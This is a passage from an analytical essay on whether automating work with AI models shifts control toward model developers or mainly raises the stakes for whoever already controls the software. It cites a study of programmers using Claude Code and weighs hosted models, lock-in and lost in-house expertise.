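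Evidence from programming also shows how people can come to rely on a tool that lets them do new work. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the month they first visibly used Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an earlier average of 0.9. The programmers could deliver work in these languages by specifying what they wanted and checking what the agent wrote, and Quispe and Xu do not suggest that they had learned them. Some of that work would presumably stop if Anthropic withdrew access, even though nobody had lost a task to the agent.

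The reliance may be only partial, because about two-thirds of the increase remained after the researchers excluded all changes that credited Claude as a co-author. Some programmers may also have adopted the tool because they had already decided to start a project in an unfamiliar language.

### Raising the stakes or deciding who has control

On this evidence, automation mostly makes control matter more and has less effect on who holds it. When a firm replaces its accounts clerk with software, whoever can change the software gains influence, because the clerk can no longer correct it. The firm gains that influence if the software is a downloaded model on its own server, but shares it with the developer if the model is hosted.

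Supporters of the original claim can object that this distinguishes too sharply between having control and having control that matters. When a bank dismisses its loan officers, the developer of a hosted model, which could previously change only recommendations, can change who gets a loan. An applicant would reasonably say that the developer had gained control, even if its contract and servers were the same as before. The objection is right for hosted systems, and counting the developer's powers does not capture this change. But it supports the narrower claim that automation increases the influence of whichever company can already change the system.

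Their best reply is that the choice to automate and the choice of who runs the system aren't independent. A company that wants to hand over long and difficult tasks has reason to choose the most capable models, which are hosted. It then builds its procedures around one of them, which makes leaving harder, as some technology chiefs have already found. Once it has lost the people who understood the work, it may be unable to judge a competitor's model, let alone adapt an open-weight one. In that case automation would magnify the developer's existing control and, over several years, remove the deployer's means of taking control back.

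This is plausible for work that is hard to evaluate and changes often. It is much less plausible for routine work, which is also the easiest to automate. Before deciding whether to replace a clerk, a firm can test a downloaded model on last year's invoices, for which it already has the correct answers. If a firm has left its software development to a model for five years, it can test a new model on its old code, but it may have nobody left who can judge the quality of the new code.
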